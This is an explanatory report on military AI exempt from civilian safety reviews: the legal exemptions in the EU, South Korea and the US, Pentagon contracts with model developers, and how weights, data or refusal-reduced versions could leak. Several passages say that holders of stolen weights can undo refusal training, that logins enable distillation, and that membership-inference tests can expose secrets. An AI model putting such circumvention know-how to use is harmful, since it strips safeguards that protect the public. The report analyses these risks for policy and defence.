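# How AI systems built under defence exemptions can spread to civilian, foreign and criminal users

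## Military AI and the civilian reviews it is excused from

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for tasks such as drafting memos, planning supply routes, sifting intercepted messages and choosing targets. A growing number of laws require the makers of civilian AI to assess, test and document their products, but many of these laws make an exception for systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes. A system covered by such an exception is an exempt system.

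Exempt systems can spread beyond the forces that ordered them. Older military and intelligence tools have spread when thieves stole software, engineers changed employers, governments sold equipment to allies, and companies found civilian buyers for products they first built for a ministry. There is much less evidence about AI, and many claims about how it spreads are inferences from those older tools.

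### Models, weights and the software around them

Much of the AI that the US military has bought since 2024 consists of large language models, the kind of program behind public chatbots. Engineers train these models on enormous quantities of text until they can continue and answer text. Training produces a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to calculate the answer to a user's question a fragment at a time. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer and train it further to change how it behaves. Most customers never hold the file and instead send their requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Some models, however, are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights.

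Developers wrap the model in other software, such as a chat window, filters that screen requests and answers, and connections to search engines, databases or programs that run code. A model that can use such tools and take several steps without asking its user each time is an agent.

Protections are built into different parts of this package. The clearest public description concerns Claude, the model of the US company Anthropic, because Anthropic sued the government in 2026 and a federal judge had to set out the facts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, which is one reason it refuses certain requests. Separate software watches for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in. Customers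 also accept a usage policy, which is only a promise. Only the training is in the weights, so a thief who copied the file would not get the monitoring software or be bound by the policy.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

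Government agencies can have ordinary reasons to need a version of a model that refuses fewer requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the model usable for people who work on dangerous diseases. Analysts who study enemy weapons have the same problem, because they need answers that the general public should not get.

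### What a civilian review asks for

A civilian safety review is the risk assessment, testing, documentation, registration and incident reporting that AI laws require of civilian developers and users. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, is the broadest of these laws.

The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, so a company that wants to sell European employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates must first work out whom it could harm and how. The tool might mark down women who spent some years out of work raising children, for example, and the company has to check its training data for patterns that would cause this. It must test the tool's accuracy against measures set in advance, write technical documentation that a regulator could check, build in automatic record-keeping, and design the tool so that a person can understand a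 ranking and overrule it. For hiring tools, the company itself judges whether it has met the Act's requirements, with no outside inspector. It then signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. Employers who buy the tool must tell applicants that they use it. If the tool later turns out to have caused serious harm, the company must report this to a national authority, in most cases within 15 days.

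None of those steps would apply if an intelligence service ordered the same ranking tool and used it only to sort possible informants.

The civilian review's requirements mostly concern harm to the people the tool judges, and very few concern theft. The company must make the tool reasonably secure against tampering, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to protect the model itself. This weakens any argument that skipping the review leaves a system easier to steal.

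The United States, the best-documented buyer of military AI, has no general federal law of this kind. Civilian developers there are subject mostly to state laws, and federal agencies to rules the government writes for its own use of AI.

Military AI systems still go through military checks. The Defense Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and officials separately approved Claude for controlled but unclassified data. A department directive requires testing of autonomous weapons before deployment. These checks cover whether a supplier can keep secrets and whether a weapon works as designed. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons and may lack the data to check proprietary systems.

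### Who builds military AI now

At the start of President Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) used generative AI, mostly through what James Mazol, a department official, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and similar places. By September 2026, when Mazol spoke at a conference covered in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), the department had switched almost entirely to commercial suppliers.

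The change began in July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to 200 million dollars. The office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach" and gave few details. A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act later produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to combat.

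The contracts also set up a two-way exchange. The companies could receive test datasets built around military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, join simulated crises with military staff, and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The exchange also matters for leaks because it places military knowledge inside companies that sell to the public.

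An amendment of 27 February 2026 put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Under it, OpenAI engineers work alongside military staff and can deploy as far forward as regional commands. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and updates, and that the company does not supply versions without safety training. If so, OpenAI can see and do much more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. Outsiders cannot check this against the contract, because the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight. The file released to The Intercept also included a document, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call an unsigned draft, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates".

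Anthropic's own expansion failed because the department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its products. The California judge found this unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate challenge, denied Anthropic's petitions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then most of the work had moved off Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90 per cent had already moved, including all of the work on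 Maven. Maven is the targeting and battlefield data system that the software company Palantir builds, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

Other suppliers had filled the gap. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to the department that July. She complained that officials had released virtually no details of the contracts and no meaningful information about limits on use (Warren, 2026).

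Most military staff encounter this technology on GenAI.mil, an unclassified website. It launched in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini, and the department added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil in August 2026 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site and about half a million used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's all-time total, so the two numbers presumably count different things. Mazol also said that the department would put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks and in its most restricted programmes.

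A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would make companies with AI contracts of 100 million dollars or more tell the US defence department who can access their models' weights, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described it as a proposal in October 2026. Banks presents it as a defence against insiders who take, sell or disclose what they are authorised to access.

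### Proliferation, misuse and independent development

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to people its owner did not intend to have it, or to uses its owner did not approve. The second case includes tools that move into a new setting, as when an army's surveillance software ends up with the local police.

The spread of a model to new users differs from misuse by its intended user. Suppose an analyst with a valid login to a classified network used a model to pry into the private lives of American citizens. That would be an abuse, and perhaps a crime, but the model would still be where its owner put it, and no new group would have gained access to it. Securing the weights better would not have prevented the abuse.

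If a rival laboratory independently trains an equally able model on its own data, nothing has leaked, however unwelcome the result. Theft does less harm when equally good models are available to download, because the criminal gains little by stealing. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities, falls between theft and independent development. The copier never touches the original file, and someone who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether it was copied or developed independently.

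Ownership can be unclear too. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies bring the models, and the military brings missions, threats and test data. If a company uses what it learned to improve its commercial product, the company has approved the new use, but the military customer may not have. Even if everyone agreed, a legal question remains, because civilian law applies again at the system's return to scope, the point when somebody puts an exempt system to a non-exempt use.

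Military AI can reach other users by four main routes. Outsiders can break in and steal weights, code or documents, or copy a tool by studying it in use. Staff can take what they know, and sometimes files, to a new employer or a buyer. A government or company can export a system lawfully and then lose control of it when the recipient passes it on, which export officials call diversion. Builders can also reuse all or part of a system in products for police forces and ordinary businesses.

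### Exploits and the people who trade them

Most of the well-documented leaks involve tools for breaking into computers. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a device or network. It is called a zero-day exploit if the software's maker does not know of the flaw and so has had zero days to fix it. Intelligence agencies pay well for zero-days and keep them secret because they work until the maker learns of the flaw and users install the fix. Some agencies write their own exploits, while others buy them from contractors or from brokers, firms that resell exploits, often to governments.

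A copy of a model's weights, like a copy of an exploit, works as well as the original, and the owner may never notice that it exists. But a software maker can make an exploit useless by repairing the flaw it relies on, while a developer cannot send out a fix that disables a stolen model.

Exemption from civilian review could make a leak of military AI more likely or its effects worse. A leak would be more likely if outside scrutiny makes developers fix weak security that they would otherwise leave alone. The effects would be worse if the leaked system refuses fewer requests than its civilian counterpart and nobody has tested how it behaves when the public uses it.

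## Which systems are exempt, and when the exemption ends

Whether a military AI system is exempt from civilian review depends on which law applies and what people are using it for at the time. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed exemption, so it is a useful basis for comparing the others.

### The European Union's exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as people sell, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "with or without modification" of the system and "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

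The words "where and in so far" tie the exemption to an activity, and the Act has no list of exempt products. The Act does not cover an army's use of a program to look for tanks in drone video, but it does cover a roads authority's use of an identical copy to measure traffic.

The exemption covers systems used "with or without modification", so an army or intelligence service can use an ordinary commercial product as it is. For example, the exemption would cover an intelligence service that used hiring software to sort possible informants. The software's maker would still have to complete the full review for the copies it sells to employers.

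The exemption applies regardless of the type of entity, so a private contractor that runs surveillance software for a defence ministry is as exempt as the ministry. For the same reason, being a ministry is not enough to qualify. If a defence ministry ran a school for soldiers' children and used AI to decide admissions, it would be hard to argue that this served a defence purpose.

The exemption covers only systems supplied exclusively for exempt purposes, so a supplier who markets one system to both an army and a police force must make it comply with the EU AI Act. The Act's *Recital 24*, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of the law that explain its articles, sets this out. Under the recital, the army may still use the system without the Act applying to that use, and the army does not take on the supplier's duties.

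The recital also explains the exclusion. Lawmakers considered public international law the better framework for military and defence work, especially the use of lethal force. They excluded national security because the EU treaty leaves it to each member state alone.

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission first proposed to leave out systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and the Slovenian government, which was chairing talks among the member states, added national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper that seven other campaign groups endorsed, proposed dropping the blanket national security exemption and requiring governments to show that any exemption was necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers did not adopt this proposal. They also removed the word "developed",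 so the exclusion no longer depends on whether a system was first built for military or civilian use.

The campaigners also complained that nobody had defined "military purposes". The EU treaty mentions military assets, military means and operations with military implications, but not military purposes. Their example was soldiers on a peacekeeping mission using cameras that identify faces and guess emotions. The soldiers belong to an army, but their task is close to policing. The final Act added "defence" to the exempt purposes and defined none of the three, so it is still hard to say whether the exemption covers those cameras.

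### Return to scope

An exempt system falls under the Act if it is used, even temporarily, for another purpose. Recital 24 gives civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes as examples. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose should make sure that it complies, unless it already does.

Suppose an army lends a program that picks out faces in a crowd to a city's police for one festival weekend. Because the police are using it for law enforcement, they must make it comply with the Act. They did not build it and may have no access to its training data or test results. The Act did not require the army to keep the documents that a civilian review would need, so those documents may not exist.

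A system that loses its exemption does not always face a full review. The Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and to a few other uses. If a city borrowed an army program to count empty parking spaces, the Act would apply but impose few requirements.

The sentence that makes the new user responsible for compliance appears only in the recital, which can help judges interpret the Act but is not binding by itself. The end of the exemption has a stronger legal basis, because it follows from the words "exclusively" and "in so far" in Article 2(3). A court could therefore agree that the Act applies to the festival weekend and still have to look elsewhere in the Act to decide whether the police, the army or the original builder is responsible.

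The rule is also aimed at people who intend to obey the law. A gang that steals a military model will not comply with requirements such as technical documentation, and European regulators may have no power over a foreign army that resells one outside Europe. Even among lawful users, how well the rule works depends on police forces and companies recognising that they have triggered it.

### The argument that the exemption breaks EU law

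In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case that the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net had brought over the surveillance of communications data. The court held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself, rejecting governments' argument that national security put their surveillance rules beyond EU law. When a government places obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies.

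Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, that Article 2(3) ignores the court's distinction between purely governmental activity and activity that involves private firms. The Act exempts both, "regardless of the type of entity". On this argument, a judge would have to narrow the exemption, because the court's reading of the EU treaties ranks above an ordinary law such as the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou also notes that member states tried to put almost identical wording into a proposed law on electronic privacy in 2021, shortly after the ruling.

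The 2020 case does not fully support the argument, because it was about governments that tried to remove their own measures from existing EU rules. With the AI Act, EU lawmakers themselves chose what the new law would cover, and it is not clear that the treaties oblige them to regulate military contractors. Vogiatzoglou qualifies the claim with "arguably", and no case had tested it when the article appeared in December 2024.

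The article also argues, more convincingly, that data protection law still applies when an exempt system uses personal data that private companies or the police collected. An intelligence service that feeds phone companies' customer records into an exempt AI system avoids the AI Act's testing and documentation requirements but gains no exemption from privacy law. The European Convention on Human Rights also has no general exclusion for national security, so people harmed by an exempt system could still bring a claim.

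Vogiatzoglou thought the exemption might matter little, because building a separate system only for national security customers might not be profitable. In the United States, at least, companies have since found that it is. Claude Gov and the Pentagon's version of Gemini show that the military market is big enough to support its own versions, although neither was built to avoid a European review.

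### The Council of Europe and South Korea

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits governments that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. It also allows countries not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

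The security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention is wider than the EU's in one respect. It omits the word "exclusively", so an activity only has to relate to protecting national security. Governments may still choose to apply the convention to their intelligence agencies. The convention has no equivalent of the EU's recital on who must act when a system moves to civilian work. A Verfassungsblog article calls the exemption hard to justify, because the Council's human rights convention has no such exclusion and every EU member state remains liable under it.

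South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. Under Article 4, the government specifies by decree which systems qualify. The government also promised to hold off on fines under the Act for at least a year.

The South Korean exemption differs from the EU's because it depends on a system's origin as well as its use. A commercial chatbot that an army adopts is exempt in the EU, whether or not it is modified, but on a literal reading it is not exempt in South Korea, because its developer did not build it solely for defence. The South Korean law would therefore cover most of the systems that the Pentagon now buys if a South Korean ministry bought them, unless the decree or the regulators interpret the article more generously. Any civilian use would also end the exemption, since the system would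 no longer serve defence alone.

### The United States

The US has no general federal AI law, so a US company that builds a military system often has no civilian review to be exempt from. The exemptions that do exist are in narrower rules.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs the federal government's own use of AI and replaced the Biden administration's rules. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and ensure that people can oversee it. Like the rules it replaced, the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

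Federal law defines a national security system by what the system does. The definition covers systems that are used for intelligence work, code-breaking or commanding forces, are part of a weapon, or are critical to military or intelligence missions. It leaves out routine administrative software, such as programs for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel, unless the information in it is classified. Some Pentagon systems are therefore not exempt. A classified version of ChatGPT that helps choose targets is a national security system. An unclassified tool that ranks applicants for a Pentagon desk job probably is not, and the ordinary federal rules should apply to it.

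California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Its main requirements are that developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws for frontier developers based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

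The California law has no general exemption for military AI. It yields only to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract forbade a company to reveal that a classified version of its model exists, for example, the company would not have to publish the report the law would otherwise require on that version, but it would still have to meet the law's other requirements wherever the contract allowed. Such conflicts should be rare, because the law lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. The exception for federal contracts does not cover duties in New York or Illinois, whose legislatures decide separately what yields to a federal contract.

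### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a federal process for testing AI models that could be used for hacking. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

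A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

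The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, the administration had agreed to produce documents to settle a dispute with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration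 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order contains no exemption for military AI, and hardly needs one because the scheme is voluntary. But its design makes military versions easy to miss, because the 30 days of access come before a release to other partners, and a version that goes only to the armed forces may never have such a release. The order also reverses the usual direction of scrutiny by letting a military agency examine civilian models before the public gets them, while giving no civilian agency a comparable look at the models the military uses. The NSA is in an awkward position because it judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are and is also the kind of agency that would want to use them.

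In late September Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also signed a one-page accord. It calls for companies to hire an outside evaluator to check their controls and to give the findings to a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A company that ignored the accord in its defence work would not be breaking the law.

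### Purpose, customer and contract

Public arguments about "the military exemption" often mix up three rules. One is a purpose exemption, such as the EU's, which depends on what people use the system for. It can end as soon as that use changes, even if the software and its owner stay the same.

A customer exemption depends on who is using the system. The US federal rules contain a limited one: some of their requirements do not apply to the intelligence agencies at all. Under this kind of exemption, an agency could use AI even for an ordinary office task, and the exemption would end only when the system passed to a different organisation. The EU's Act does not work this way, though critics sometimes describe it as if it did. However, a security service that labelled all its work "national security" could get much the same result if nobody challenged the label.

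A contract exemption, such as California's, suspends only the duty that conflicts with the contract. But the company and the agency write the contract themselves, so a strict secrecy clause could create the conflict that excuses the company. Outsiders would struggle to check this, since the government has blacked out large parts of its AI contracts.

None of these rules applies when a company relaxes its own conditions for a customer. No law was involved when Anthropic allowed Claude Gov to help with foreign intelligence analysis, because the limits were in the company's own usage policy, which it could change. A supplier can therefore sell a military customer a model with weaker safeguards in a country that has no exemption, provided no law there requires the safeguards.

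### Four hard cases

If a company sells the same system to an army for planning and to a bank for deciding who gets a loan, it must make the system comply with the EU's AI Act, because judging a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. The army's use is exempt. Verfassungsblog's article concludes that a supplier with both kinds of customer would have to develop at least two systems, one that complies and one that does not. The recital, however, would let the company sell one compliant system to both, and the company would need a second version only if the army wanted something the compliant one will not do. In South Korea, a literal reading of the law would cover even the army's copy.

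An arms company builds a drone-control program with its own money and has not yet found a buyer. The AI Act does not cover the program, but the reason may have nothing to do with defence. Under the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, research, development and prototyping before release are outside the Act for every developer. Once the company offers the program for sale, it needs a different exemption. If it sells only to armies, Article 2(3) provides one. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pointed out that the draft left this unclear for products nobody had ordered, but the final wording exempts systems placed on the market for military purposes, whoever places them there. If the company instead offers the program to border police, the Act applies.

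Prototypes may be the least examined of the systems that could leak, because they have had no civilian review and military customers usually test a product only once they are considering buying it.

The better reading is that the Act covers police who use a tool against terrorism. A government that wants the exemption could cite the Court of Justice, which included terrorism in its definition of national security in 2020. But terrorism is also a crime, and the Act defines law enforcement as the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crimes, including protection against threats to public security. Under Recital 24, using a system for law enforcement brings it back within scope.

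The court distinguishes threats to national security, which it considers serious and specific, from threats to public security, which it considers general and permanent. This distinction is difficult to apply in advance because a developer cannot know which kind of threat its customers will face. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law similarly observed that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for a bomb threat. It cited Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally for national security but was allegedly also used by police forces.

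Losing the exemption affects the police less than it would a private company, because the Act has special rules for law enforcement. For example, some police systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database, and police can start using a system in an emergency before its assessment is complete.

A developer might sell the public a general-purpose model and sell an army a modified version that refuses fewer requests. The developer would keep all its duties for the public model, but the modified version would be exempt as long as only the army used it. The regulator's documents would therefore describe a model that behaves differently from the one the army could lose. A police force that later obtained the military version could not use the public model's documents to show that its own copy complied.

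Read literally, the Act might require documentation for a model that a developer trained only for an army, with no public version. Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems", but the Act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose "models". The exclusion for research mentions both, so lawmakers could have named models in Article 2(3) too. A regulator would have trouble enforcing the requirement against a member state's defence ministry, especially as the treaty leaves national security to the member states.

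### The reviews that the military does instead

Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including every EU member, must check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon carries out its own legal reviews. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that suggests targets counts as a weapon, though one that drafts memos does not. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires testing and also requires senior officials to approve many types before development and again before use.

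Some of these checks have weakened. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees the testing of major weapons to 46 posts, about half its previous size. The Brennan Center objects to this cut, among other things. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive requirements that are not set by law. Officials who meet the 30-day target will probably have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests.

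## What can spread, and how long it stays valuable

Someone who gets hold of one part of a military AI system may gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the part. The weights are nearly enough for a working model. A stolen password works only until the owner cancels it, and software that feeds drone video to a model is of little use without the drones. Training data can be worth more than the model trained on it, because it shows what an army has seen.

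### Copying a model and running it

Besides the weights, a recipient needs a description of the model's design and the table that converts text into the fragments the model processes. Both files are tiny, and developers usually store them with the weights. Free software can run most open-weight models because their designs are public. A company's private model may have an unusual design, in which case a thief who took only the weights would also have to reconstruct or steal the code that runs the model.

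A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Developers often round each one to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly less accurate. At that size, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 67 minutes to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Some current models are bigger. The Chinese company Moonshot calls its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro "3T-class" on the Kimi website, presumably meaning about three trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, it would take three hours and twenty minutes to transfer over the same connection.

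Running the model costs more than moving it. The whole file has to fit in fast memory next to the processors. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven chips and in practice a server with eight. If a cloud company charged 3 dollars an hour for each chip, the server would cost 24 dollars an hour, or about 210,000 dollars a year. An intelligence service could easily afford that, a successful ransomware gang could manage it, and a hobbyist could rent the server for an afternoon.

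Users of open-weight models can avoid even that cost, because companies host these models and charge by the amount of text. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives prices for one long simulated attack on a company network. The attack cost about 85 dollars with either of two closed Anthropic models. It cost an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 1.19 dollars with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The thief's 210,000 dollars would pay for more than 4,500 attacks at 46 dollars each.

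Some strategists see the cost of chips as a barrier to proliferation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot collect enough of them. The proposal makes most sense for training, which takes far more chips than the eight in the example. A thief with a finished model needs only a few chips, and can rent them from a company that may not ask what they are for.

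Many military models are also much smaller. A program that picks out vehicles in drone video might have 50 million parameters. At 8 bits each, they would take up 50 megabytes, and an ordinary phone could run the program.

### Access, training data and connecting software

An intruder with a stolen login can send requests to a model on the owner's computers but can't copy the model file. The owner can cancel the login, limit the number of requests and read the logs, and a login for a classified network normally works only from machines on that network. These protections depend on somebody noticing the intrusion. Anthropic could not see Claude Gov's risk scores, so the military customer had to watch for misuse.

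While the login works, the intruder can save the model's answers and use them for distillation. The agency's files may be more valuable than the answers. If the agency has connected them to the model, the intruder may be able to search them in plain English.

Training data is valuable even to someone who never trains a model. A rival army could use a collection of labelled drone images to learn which of its vehicles the other side can recognise, from what height and in what weather, and change its camouflage to suit. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that data sets AI apart from other software, since the chips and methods are mostly familiar, and that governments should therefore restrict the data itself.

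The training recipe records which data the developers used, in what order and with what settings, and which experiments failed. It could save a rival laboratory months of trial and error. A criminal gang could not pay for the training, so it would have no use for the recipe. Even companies that give away their weights tend to keep the recipe secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included its data recipe.

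In a system such as Maven, connecting software gathers pictures and reports, passes them to models and puts the results on a commander's screen. A thief who took only this software would lack the sensors and secret databases it was written for. An army with the same equipment could use more of it, and a rival could study it to learn which sources the commander relies on. Software that lets an agent use ordinary tools, such as a web browser, is easier to reuse because it can work with a different model.

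Some of what makes a system work is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing, and it moves only when they do.

### How a military version may differ from the public one

The military version of a commercial model may have exactly the same weights, in which case a thief who copied them would get the commercial model. A developer can also train the model further for its military customer, to make it refuse fewer requests or to teach it from military data. This training changes the weights, so a thief would get the changes too.

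The best-known evidence about refusals is a disputed contract document. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes this document, labelled P00003, as an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The document lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It gives no examples of requests the models should stop refusing.

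OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that OpenAI rejected the wording when the department proposed it in a draft, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

The government's handling of the request makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number, P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to the reporters that the document with the refusal wording was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer,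 and some days afterwards said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The update of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all its text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The paper is good evidence that someone in the department wanted a model that rarely refuses, but weak evidence that OpenAI supplied one. However, the denials are only about a phrase, and OpenAI could train a model to answer far more military questions under a contract that never mentions refusal rates. That model could still have some safety training, as the company has publicly promised.

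Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something narrower. The public ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military planner would want that help, and a model could give it and still refuse to help design a biological weapon.

A thief who has a model's weights gains little from a version that refuses less, because they could remove the refusals from a stolen copy of the public version. AISI points out that people who hold the weights can often undo refusal training easily. Some free models also barely refuse. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in The Next Web, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Fewer refusals matter more when someone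 steals a login, because an intruder who can only send requests can't retrain the model and has to accept its refusals or find a way around them.

### What a tuned model could reveal

A model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them. The risk is greatest for text repeated many times during training, as often happens when a developer tunes a large model on a small set of documents. A model tuned on secret reports might therefore output parts of them for anyone who prompted it in the right way.

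A copied model could also reveal a secret without reproducing any of its training text. Suppose an intelligence agency tunes a model on intercepted messages from a foreign ministry, and the ministry obtains a copy. Researchers have methods for testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. If the ministry used them and found one of its own messages, it would know that someone was intercepting its communications and would change its codes.

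Khlaaf and colleagues emphasise that such attacks need only the model's outputs. They conclude that keeping weights secret does little good, and that a model built purely for the military would have the same weakness. The first conclusion goes too far. Their evidence for extracting training data comes from a study of image generators, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite for copying a model from its outputs, recovers far less than a whole model. Someone with the weights can also query the model millions of times without the owner seeing, whereas an outsider using a hosted model has to stay within its limits.

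What a thief could learn about military data from stolen weights depends largely on how the military customer uses that data. Many organisations leave the model unchanged and let it look up documents when somebody asks a question. The documents never enter the weights, so copying the weights would not reveal them. Nor would it reveal the military test data that companies could receive under the 2025 contracts, as long as they use it only to score their models. Outsiders do not know which Pentagon models, if any, developers have tuned on classified material.

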